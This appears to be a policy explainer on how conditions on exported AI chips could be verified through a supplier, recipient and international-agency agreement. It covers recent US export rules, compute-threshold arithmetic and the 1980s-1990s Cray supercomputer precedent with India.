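# Verifying conditions on exported AI chips through an agreement between supplier, recipient and international agency

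## What is exported AI compute, and what is an export condition?

An AI chip is a processor designed for the arithmetic of machine learning, especially multiplying large tables of numbers. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the US company NVIDIA. Operators install thousands of these chips in data centres, buildings with the power, cooling and fast network links that let many chips work on one problem. Developers train an AI model by using the chips to adjust the model's internal numbers repeatedly, based on a large body of data. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

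States control the shipment of such goods through export licences, which an exporter must obtain before the goods leave. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS authority over exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, according to the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). US officials therefore claim authority over a chip long after it has left the United States. An export condition is a limit on the location, holder or use of the chips that the buyer, or the buyer's government, accepts in return for supply.

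At present these conditions mostly bind companies. A three-party agreement would add governments and an international verification agency. The supplier state controls the export of the chips, or of the means to make them, under its own law, and can refuse or withdraw supply. The recipient state has the chips on its territory, so it decides whether foreign inspectors may enter and what local operators must disclose. For instance, Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Both states would authorise the agency to check compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material.

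No such agreement for AI chips appears to be in force, and published work treats one as a future possibility. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* discusses a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run. Independent scientists wrote the brief, and it does not state UN policy. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that checks first developed for US export controls could later be used for international agreements on AI.

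### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald group checks by whether they determine where the chips are, who has access to them, or what they compute. Export conditions fall into the same three groups.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, contained a condition on location. A company could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world, but it had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied and partner countries, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. The condition is still a clear example, because anyone with a reliable count of the chips at each site could tell whether the company had complied.

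Under the rule that replaced it, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 750 NVIDIA H100 chips. The law firm Katten explains in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule also extends beyond the direct customer to firms that train or provide models for such companies. Whoever checks this condition has to trace ownership and contracts, because a count of chips would not show who uses them.

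The same rule has an exemption that works as a condition on use. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), compute needs no licence under the new data-centre control if it serves only "commercial recommender systems", which shops and social networks use to rank products and posts, and if the required online report is filed. So the same chips, rented to the same Chinese retailer, may or may not need a licence depending on what they compute.

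The questions get harder in roughly that order. Avellar and Grunewald rate three of the six location checks they describe as highly effective, but none of their checks on users or uses above medium. These ratings are their own judgements of methods that could be ready within about a year, and better hardware might change them.

Verification means finding out whether a condition holds. Avellar and Grunewald define it as obtaining information that determines "with a high degree of confidence" whether a violation has occurred. Enforcement is the response to a violation, such as an investigation, a fine or a refusal to ship the next order. Either can fail without the other. An agency might detect a breach that no government punishes, or a supplier might cut off a recipient over an untested suspicion. In a three-party agreement, different parties would probably do the two jobs, since an agency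 can report a breach but has no chips to withhold. Verification also lets a recipient demonstrate that it has complied, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts among the purposes of verification.

### Why a state can control chips at all

Chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for verification through compute on this difference. Frontier developers need large numbers of chips, and clusters big enough to train a leading model fill data centres, which are easier to monitor than code. Governments can withhold chips, and inspectors can count them and measure their speed.

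Production is also concentrated. According to the Board, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Designers such as NVIDIA send TSMC their plans, and specialist firms may then package and test the chips. A government that can regulate these few companies does not have to start with thousands of buyers. The November 2026 rule takes this approach. Holland & Knight report that it requires a manufacturer or packaging firm anywhere in the world to get a licence before transferring certain advanced chips if their designer lacks "approved" or "authorized" status.

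A supplier state has strong leverage before a chip's first sale but much less after the third. Some customers buy from NVIDIA itself, and others from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. Still others buy through a handful of large distributors, which sell on to many small, scattered resellers. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that nobody could feasibly follow the full paper trail of every chip. The threat to withhold supply would also lose most of its force if a recipient could get comparable chips from makers outside the supplier's legal reach.

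### How chips differ from uranium

Uranium is the natural comparison, because international inspectors have kept account of it for decades. Chips are harder to track in most respects, but easier in one, because they come as separate items with serial numbers. Much nuclear material is powder, gas or liquid, which inspectors have to weigh and sample with some margin of error.

A reactor uses up its fuel, but a chip that finishes one training run is ready for the next, and its physical state ordinarily holds no record of the earlier job. An inspector who finds every chip in its place therefore learns very little about what the chips computed last month.

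AI chips, like uranium, have both civil and military uses. A uranium weapon requires enrichment far above the level used in most power reactors, and instruments can measure enrichment. No equivalent measurement exists for a chip, because the same processor can rank advertisements and then train a model for weapons design without any physical change.

A leading chip also falls behind within a few years, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. NVIDIA quotes benchmarks from April 2026 in which its newer B200 ran one open model for about $0.02 per million tokens (fragments of words), against $0.09 for the H100. The two tests used different software, so the chip may not account for the whole gap. Rapid ageing helps a supplier in some ways, because smuggled chips lose value relative to the newest ones and a recipient that wants to keep up must come back for the next generation.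 It also means that any limit written as a fixed number of chips soon needs revision.

The difference between chips and uranium that causes the most trouble for verification is that chips can be used remotely, while uranium has to be in the user's possession. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes remote access as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically by renting it, without receiving any hardware, software or technology. BIS had earlier advised that selling such capacity fell outside its regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 rule departs from that advice for large amounts of AI compute. It can also apply to chips already in place, since an operator that later starts to provide the restricted access must get authorisation first, according to National Law Review's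 *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

Diversion, the movement of an export to a forbidden place, person or purpose, therefore has to include giving forbidden users access to a chip. A chip can stay in its licensed rack and pass every location check while being used by a company that could not have bought it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes the same point about developers who rent capacity in another jurisdiction to avoid checks that depend on location or shipping records.

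### From a number of chips to an amount of training

Since chips differ so much in speed, US rules set many of their limits in processing power. The measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines by this formula, with the result added up over all the processing units on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

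MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (A × B + C), in trillions per second. It is multiplied by 2 because datasheets count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. Chips often run about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by bit length puts both speeds on one scale. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. The speeds must be for "dense" matrices, without the gain some chips get from skipping zeros in "sparse" ones.

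NVIDIA lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits for the SXM version of the H100. That figure assumes sparsity, and the dense figure is half as large, 989.5, as a university computing page, Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, confirms. The dense figure already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The legal threshold behind the user condition is 12,000,000 TPP, or 758 chips, which is consistent with the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA cites from TechCrunch. Using the sparse figure instead would give 379 chips.

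TPP measures speed. To get training compute, one multiplies the chips' combined speed by the running time and by utilisation, the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Assume 16-bit arithmetic, 40% utilisation and 90 days, which is 7.776 million seconds. Then 750 H100s perform

750 × (9.895 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.776 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The United States has approved sales of 35,000 chips of NVIDIA's GB300 class to single buyers in the Gulf. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 at 360,000 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 5,000 per chip. The vendor specification *NVIDIA GB300*, from SuperX, marks this figure as sparse too, so the dense speed is 2,500. At 4 bits, the dense speed is 15,000, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. Since the highest score counts, the chip's TPP is 15,000 × 4, or 60,000.

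| Chips | Dense 16-bit operations per second, each | TPP, each | Total TPP | FLOP in 90 days at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 15,832 | 11.9 million | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 200 GB300 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 60,000 | 12 million | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 35,000 GB300 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 60,000 | 2.1 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

A weakness of TPP is that two sets of chips with the same total can provide different amounts of training compute, depending on the precision the user chooses after delivery. In the middle row, 200 GB300s (fewer than three racks) reach the same threshold as 758 H100s but do about a third less training at 16 bits, because their TPP is based on their 4-bit speed. A developer who could train at lower precision would get much more out of them.

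The word "chip" is also ambiguous. The table counts each GB300 as one processor, but NVIDIA builds that processor from two pieces of silicon that act as one. In the previous GB200 generation, NVIDIA used the name "superchip" for a module with two processors. If a licence for 35,000 units meant such modules, the last figure in the table would double to about 5.4 × 10²⁶. An agreement would have to specify which object inspectors should count.

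Leading developers seldom publish their training compute, so comparisons with the largest runs can only be rough. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest runs of 2025 at a few times 10²⁶. On those figures, a 90-day run at the 12,000,000 TPP threshold would use about a ninth of GPT-4's training compute and 1% or less of that of the largest 2025 runs. In the same 90 days, the 35,000 GB300s could supply about thirteen times GPT-4's training compute, which is in the range of the largest 2025 runs. The largest runs have probably grown since. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months over the past decade, and at that pace the largest runs of late 2026 would use 10²⁷ FLOP or more.

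The 90 days are also an assumption, and the threshold does not limit how long the chips can run. At the same utilisation, the 750 H100s would perform 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year and match the estimate for GPT-4 in a little over two years.

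## What conditions does the United States now set on exported AI chips, and who checks them?

BIS has written several sets of conditions for AI chips since 2024, and the 12,000,000 TPP threshold is part of the newest. Earlier sets capped how many chips a country could import, restricted which companies could hold them, or set security requirements for the building. The sets also differ in who reports to BIS and whether anyone may inspect the site, and two of the most ambitious are no longer in force.

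### The legal leverage

BIS lists the goods it controls, including the most advanced AI chips and the servers that contain them, and sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Groups D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise other security or missile concerns, and group A:5 covers close partners. Since late 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to most countries in the three D groups. By default, BIS would approve applications for places such as Saudi Arabia and refuse those for China, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023).

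Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss many of them. BIS regulates them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over a product made abroad if certain US technology or software was used directly to make it, or if essential equipment in the factory derives from such technology. Advanced chip factories depend heavily on US equipment. In October 2023 BIS extended the rule to controlled chips going to any company, wherever located, with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence much as its parent in Shanghai does.

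BIS can also cut off a company by putting it on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company any goods under BIS's authority, and BIS usually refuses to grant one. A data centre operator that wants the next generation of chips therefore has good reason to avoid being listed.

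However, the list covers only the companies it names, so a listed company may be able to buy through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed parties, according to the law firm Steptoe (2025). BIS suspended this rule two months later, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

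### The withdrawn schemes of 2024 and 2025

In September 2024 BIS announced a validated end-user scheme for data centres. A foreign data centre went through one demanding review of its physical and computer security. US exporters could then ship to it under a general authorisation instead of applying for a licence for each order, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Approved operators, like other validated end users, had to accept on-site reviews by US officials.

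The host government also had to assure the US government that technology received under the scheme would be "safe and secure" (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). This scheme came closest of all the US schemes so far to a three-party agreement, because the operator, the supplier state and the recipient state each took on a duty, although US officials would still have done all the inspecting.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided validated end users into two categories. A "universal" validated end user had to come from the United States or a close ally, and could build data centres almost anywhere. It had to keep 75% of its chips in the United States and partner countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. A "national" validated end user could build only in specified places and up to a specified scale. Both had to report to BIS, according to Mondaq.

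The rule also set limits by country. Eighteen allies could import without a cap, and BIS would normally refuse applications for arms-embargoed countries. Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, about 50,000 H100s. A government that made satisfactory security commitments to the United States could receive up to double that allocation, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A three-party agreement would probably also need to reward governments for making commitments.

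A national cap is harder to check than a cap on one company, because someone has to add up the purchases of every buyer in the country. Small orders made this even harder, because any one customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s) without a licence, and BIS would have had to notice if several apparently separate customers were really one.

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule but left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. During that time, exporters had to distinguish what the regulations required from what BIS was enforcing. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, added to the confusion, although Holland & Knight (2026) noted that the office cannot force BIS to enforce a rule. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed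 licences for chips meant for companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau.

### Approvals for G42 and Humain, November 2025

After setting aside the AI Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration negotiated with governments one at a time. It agreed an AI cooperation framework with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025 and signed an AI partnership with Saudi Arabia that November. The same month, the Commerce Department authorised two state-linked companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each.

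Each approval covers about 2.1 billion TPP. That is more than two and a half times the default allocation that the AI Diffusion Rule would have given the buyer's entire country, and about a third more than the doubled allocation for governments that made security commitments.

The department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but its announcement did not say how often G42 and Humain must report, what they must disclose, or whether US officials may enter their data centres. Confidential terms may be adequate for BIS, but they are of little use to a third country that wants to know whether the chips are under control, and an outside agency could not check compliance without seeing them.

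Under an earlier arrangement, Microsoft took on part of the policing of G42. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed a binding agreement on the secure and responsible use of AI, developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. Microsoft probably sees more of G42's operations than a visiting official would, but it would be accusing a company in which it has a large investment.

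### Sales to China, January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to presume that it would refuse applications to send advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026 it began to consider some of them case by case, and in return it required exporters to make a long series of certifications. BIS reviews applications this way only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can exchange data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 qualifies, but the GB300, with a TPP of 60,000, does not.

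Under the rule's volume cap, the total TPP of a chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States since that model went on sale there. If US customers have received 400,000 H200s, for instance, Chinese customers may receive at most 200,000. Nobody has to visit China to check this, because both figures come from sales records. BIS can also compare the Chinese figure with export filings, but for sales within the United States it relies mainly on the seller's evidence.

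An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It chooses a representative sample from each batch and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the licence application. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason.

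This is the only current US rule under which an outside body does some of the checking. An international agency could do the same job in much the same way, since the laboratory's independence depends more on its ownership and fees than on its nationality. But the laboratory's certificate covers only the chip's performance on the day of the test, not what happens once the chip is running in Shenzhen.

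For that, BIS turns back to the companies. The exporter must give it:

- a description of the buyer's physical security and of its procedures for screening customers;
- a list of intended remote users who are in, or whose company is from, China, Russia, Iran or one of several other named countries;
- confirmation that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no forbidden user will get remote access.

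If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will share model weights with anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A customer could break this condition in a few hours without moving a chip or changing anything a visitor to the data centre would notice.

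BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant certifications, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. The rule does not provide for US inspectors to enter Chinese data centres and gives the Chinese government no role. The evidence on volume and performance is therefore strong, because someone can check both on US soil, but the evidence on who uses the chips and for what is weak, because nobody can check that there.

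The rule also treats the same buyer differently depending on where it puts the chips. BIS will consider an application to export H200s to a Chinese company's data centre in China, but it still presumes it will refuse one for the same company's data centre in Malaysia. This is an odd way to find out what the chips are doing, because US officials are generally more likely to get access in Malaysia. It may make more sense as a way to keep Chinese demand within a volume that BIS can count.

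### The United Arab Emirates, July 2026

Whether advanced AI chips need a US licence for export to the UAE depends mainly on who will receive and use them. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE into country group A:5 from 10 July 2026, but kept the licence requirement for these chips unless the recipient and all end users are approved. UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, are approved, but state-owned corporations and government contractors are not approved automatically. Eight US companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, are also approved, along with their subsidiaries.

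G42 and its cloud company Core42 have approval for 270 days, until 6 April 2027. In the rule, BIS expects them to "become U.S. companies" by then but does not explain what that would involve. If they do not, they must apply to keep their status. Even if they became US companies, the chips would remain in the UAE, where the government controls access to the site.

Other companies can ask to join the list. BIS weighs their "compliance capabilities and track record", among other things, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Approval is therefore an advance check on the company as a whole, after which it can receive any number of chips without a licence.

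The rule deprives BIS of much of the information that licence applications used to provide. It adds no regular report on where approved companies install their chips or who rents them, and in the published table the address column for G42 and Core42 contains only the word "reserved". BIS expects the rule as a whole, which also covers goods other than chips, to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

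Some checking on the ground remains possible. BIS has an export control officer presence in the UAE and says it works closely with UAE authorities to stop smuggling networks from routing US goods through the country. The UAE also has its own export control system. The two states therefore cooperate as supplier and recipient, but the rule does not specify what the UAE must let US officials see.

### Remote access, November 2026

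After October 2023, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top-ten importers of AI chips, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes largely to data centres that served China from abroad. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets this rental business. It is an interim final rule that binds companies from 19 November 2026, but its terms may change because the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

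#### How the limit works

Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on what it knows about the data centre's customers from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. Under US export rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026), so an exporter cannot protect itself by ignoring obvious signs.

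The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is the same whatever an operator's size, so it is stricter for large operators. An operator with 35,000 GB300s would reach it by renting about 0.6% of its capacity to Chinese companies. An operator with 700 H100s could rent all of them to Chinese companies and stay below it, although another rule might then apply.

Separate sites count as "linked data centres" if they operate as a single pool, for example by sharing resources or balancing work, and their capacity is then added together. Suppose a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at one site and 500 at another. Each set has a TPP of about 7.9 million, which is below the limit, but the combined 15.8 million is above it. Whether the company needs a licensed supplier depends on how the sites are connected, so an inspector would have to examine the network as well as count the chips.

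An inspector would also have to know whose use to add together. Katten says the limit applies to access by "a" restricted-country company, while Holland & Knight refers to "companies". If BIS applied the limit to each company separately, ten unrelated Chinese customers could each rent 11 million TPP from the same data centre, even though their combined use would exceed the limit nine times over. A three-party agreement with a similar condition should state whether its limit applies to each company or to all of them combined.

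#### Who has to find out

Companies in the supply chain do most of the checking. The data centre screens its customers, including for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in restricted countries. The exporter must obtain information about that screening and be able to provide it. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten and Holland & Knight. National Law Review describes such a refusal as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

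When chips are used indirectly, information about the user may have to pass through several companies to reach the exporter. Suppose a data centre in Thailand rents 1,000 H100s to a software company in Singapore, which uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai. The exporter needs to learn about the client from the data centre, which can learn about it only from the software company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give a supplier the right to such information.

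The presumption is a clever part of the rule because a data centre that refuses to answer may lose its next delivery, and BIS does not have to prove that the refusal hides anything. An international agreement could apply the same presumption to an operator that refuses to let inspectors in. But it is much less effective against lies. If the software company invents a client in Jakarta, every record in the chain may look complete, and every company that passes the record along has a commercial reason to accept it.

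An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that providing the restricted access later would require BIS's authorisation. Operators that already provide this access have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for this period. Chips already in transit when the rule took effect had a separate 30-day grace period.

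For the exemption for commercial recommender systems, BIS relies on a report from the company that claims it.

#### The five added countries

Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who rents them. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Katten says the recipients must file them, whereas Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the exporter, reexporter or transferor must.

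An exporter knows how many chips it shipped and to which address, but only the operator knows whether they are still there and who uses them. A monthly report from the exporter is therefore a good record of supply, but BIS would learn little from it about diversion unless the operator contributes to it.

BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and it lists possible responses, such as import restrictions or a lower status under US export controls. Unlike in the 2024 scheme, it does not ask the five governments for assurances. They risk a penalty for failing to act, but the rule contains no agreed description of what they should do and no way for them to show that they have done it.

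#### What changes for the UAE

The July rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had stopped enforcing that requirement for most countries but kept enforcing it for the UAE. The November rule removes the worldwide requirement, so it names the UAE separately. Holland & Knight report that the rule again exempts transactions in which all the parties concerned have approval.

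Approved companies are probably still subject to the new limit on remote access, because BIS put it in part 744 of the regulations and, according to the Federal Register, approval does not override the end-use controls in that part. If the limit does apply, G42 can generally import chips without a licence, but would need one for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP. BIS knows from G42's approved status who holds the chips, but would still need evidence about who rents them.

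#### Doubts about BIS's authority

BIS may not have the legal power to regulate remote access in this way. The rule departs from its earlier advice on rented capacity, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A court might agree with that earlier view. But the rule is partly a condition on exporting the chips, which BIS clearly can regulate, so a successful challenge might remove only the parts that apply to operators after delivery.

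BIS also claims that some of this activity was already illegal. Since 2023 its rules have required a licence for advanced chips "for an entity" from a restricted country. It now says that this wording always covered chips in a third country if such an entity was their exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50% of the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies that broke the rule because they read it more narrowly to report their own violations. Many may be reluctant, since even a good-faith disclosure would admit a violation. An agency that depends on honest declarations would face the same reluctance whenever a supplier state reinterpreted the conditions retroactively.

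### Who does the checking?

The conditions have changed a great deal in two years, but most of the information still comes from companies.

| Measure | Main condition | Who reports to BIS | Checks beyond company reports | Part of the recipient government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre scheme, 2024 (withdrawn) | Security of an approved site | Operator | On-site reviews by US officials | Gives assurances |
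| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (never enforced) | Location and national totals | Approved operators | US review of approved operators | Can earn a larger allocation through commitments |
| G42 and Humain approvals, 2025 | Security, up to 35,000 chips each | Buyers | Not public | Broader AI agreements with the United States |
| China rule, January 2026 | Volume, performance, remote users | Exporter | US laboratory tests before export; BIS confirms certifications | None |
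| UAE rule, July 2026 | Holder and end users have approval | No new regular report | BIS officer presence in the UAE | Cooperates in monitoring trade |
| Remote access rule, November 2026 | Access by restricted-country companies | Exporters and operators | BIS can examine diligence records | Faces penalties if it tolerates evasion |

Under any of these rules, BIS officials can visit a foreign company before or after a shipment to carry out an end-use check. BIS has little capacity for these checks. In the early 2020s, it had roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad and made about 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year across every kind of controlled export.

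Even if the number of checks has since doubled, BIS could visit only a sample of the sites and customers that the November rule affects. Sites are easier to check than customers, because the biggest data centres hold a large share of the chips and a few officers could visit them often. But a large data centre may have hundreds of customers, and their use of the chips can change between visits. Checking customers also requires people who can trace corporate ownership and read cloud records, which is different work from confirming that a shipment reached the right address.

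Self-reporting provides some assurance because a false statement to BIS can lead to prosecution or a listing, and large suppliers such as NVIDIA and Microsoft have a lot to lose. BIS can also check different companies' records against each other, for example by comparing an exporter's shipments with an operator's customer files. The weakest evidence probably comes from small resellers and newly formed cloud companies, which have less to lose and can close before anyone investigates. Several known smuggling cases involved such intermediaries.

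None of these measures gives an international agency a role. Exporters and operators report to BIS, which alone decides whether a condition has been met and what to do if it has not. A recipient government that disputes an accusation has no neutral body to appeal to, and a third country has to trust the US account. The recipient's own records could begin to fill this gap. If Malaysia's data centres have to disclose their GPU imports, as planned, an agency with access to both sets of records could compare those disclosures with the monthly reports to BIS and investigate any differences. No current rule provides for such a comparison.

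## How were conditions on exported supercomputers checked in the 1980s and 1990s?

The closest precedent for conditions on AI chips is the export of supercomputers, machines far faster than the ordinary computers of their day. US and Japanese companies made almost all of them in the 1980s. Customers bought them to forecast the weather or design aircraft, but the machines could also simulate a nuclear explosion or the flight of a missile. US officials therefore attached conditions to some sales and kept one computer in India under US guard for years, but no international agency took part.

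### The Cray sale to India

India wanted at least two supercomputers to predict the monsoon and was interested in machines from Cray Research, a Minnesota company. Some officials in Washington feared that the technology would leak to the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, or that India would use it for military work against Pakistan.

After a year of deadlock, the United States and India reached a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986. The terms were secret, but US negotiators had apparently dropped their demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to make surprise inspections, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. India regarded both demands as infringements of its sovereignty. It also had some bargaining power because it could buy from Japan instead. The United States and Japan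 had agreed on rules for competing over the sale that November, but US officials soon complained that the Japanese were ignoring the rules.

In October 1987 the governments signed two agreements, one for the sale and one with guidelines for later computer exports. India had asked for the dual-processor XMP-24 but settled for the single-processor XMP-14, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A weaker machine limits what the buyer can do even if nobody inspects it after delivery, provided the buyer cannot upgrade it. The performance cap in the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China works the same way.

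*Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the computer went to the National Medium Range Weather Forecasting Centre in New Delhi and remained under direct US security until 1994. The United States barred its use for space and nuclear research. So although US negotiators had reportedly given up the right to run the machine, they still had some control over who used it.

Some evidence suggests that the condition on users worked. In 1992 the Times of India complained that engineers working on a combat aircraft and on surface-to-surface missiles had asked to use the weather computer for urgent calculations and had failed to get access. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) reported that Cray cited the complaint as proof that its safeguards were adequate. But these engineers had openly stated what they wanted, so the incident is little evidence of whether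 the guards would have noticed an authorised forecaster running a weapons calculation at night. A ten-day forecast took about five hours, which left the machine time for other work.

A second sale failed because US officials argued for two years without agreeing on how to make sure the machine would not help design nuclear weapons or missiles. Cray had built the $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the machine's technology was 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

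Meanwhile, Indian engineers had linked up to 256 small, readily available computers into a supercomputer called Param. Auerbach reported that the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy, though far less powerful than the best Crays. India could use Param in its nuclear programme without anyone's permission, and had already sold Params to two research institutes in Russia.

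Opponents of the sale still considered the outcome a success, because India had to spend years building what it could not buy. They may have been partly right. According to Martin and Raghuram, India's main nuclear research centre was planning in 1996 to buy a Cray for high-speed jobs, because its own parallel machines would have needed modification. Param was apparently an imperfect substitute, but it was good enough to weaken the US position in later negotiations.

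### What the United States and Japan required

The United States and Japan were the two main suppliers, so either could undercut the other's conditions. In 1984 they agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. According to Johnston's *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (1998), the arrangement worked fairly well at first because supercomputers were large, rare and dependent on prolonged support from the manufacturer, which made them hard to acquire or use in secret. But US companies complained that Japan enforced the guidelines less strictly.

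The two governments agreed on tighter controls in June 1991. They defined a supercomputer as any machine faster than 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), the measure of speed that US export rules then used. They would apply strict safeguards to sales to countries that raised security or proliferation concerns, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and consult each other before every such sale. They also hoped to bring in European countries whose companies were starting to make supercomputers, according to the *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (1991).

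The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* lists four safeguards at the buyer's site:

- constant monitoring of the computer by security personnel;
- inspection of programs and software, including audits of the computer's activities;
- limits on access by certain individuals;
- limits on the types of program that users could run.

Together these covered the machine's location, users and use. The consultations addressed the risk that a buyer that disliked one supplier's safeguards could go to the other. A three-party agreement on AI chips would need something similar if a second state could supply comparable chips.

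The written conditions later became more detailed. By the late 1990s, US regulations let officials choose from up to 36 safeguards, according to the U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers* (1999). The committee, usually called the Cox Committee, was investigating technology transfers to China. One safeguard was a daily inspection of usage logs, which recorded who had used the computer and when. Another was a quarterly audit by an independent consultant, which an international agency could in principle have carried out.

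The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)* contains a later standard plan that the buyer had to sign. The buyer promised not to upgrade the computer or combine it with others without permission, to keep usage records for at least two years, and to accept inspections at short notice. Inspectors could analyse any program that had run on the machine and check whether each user was acceptable.

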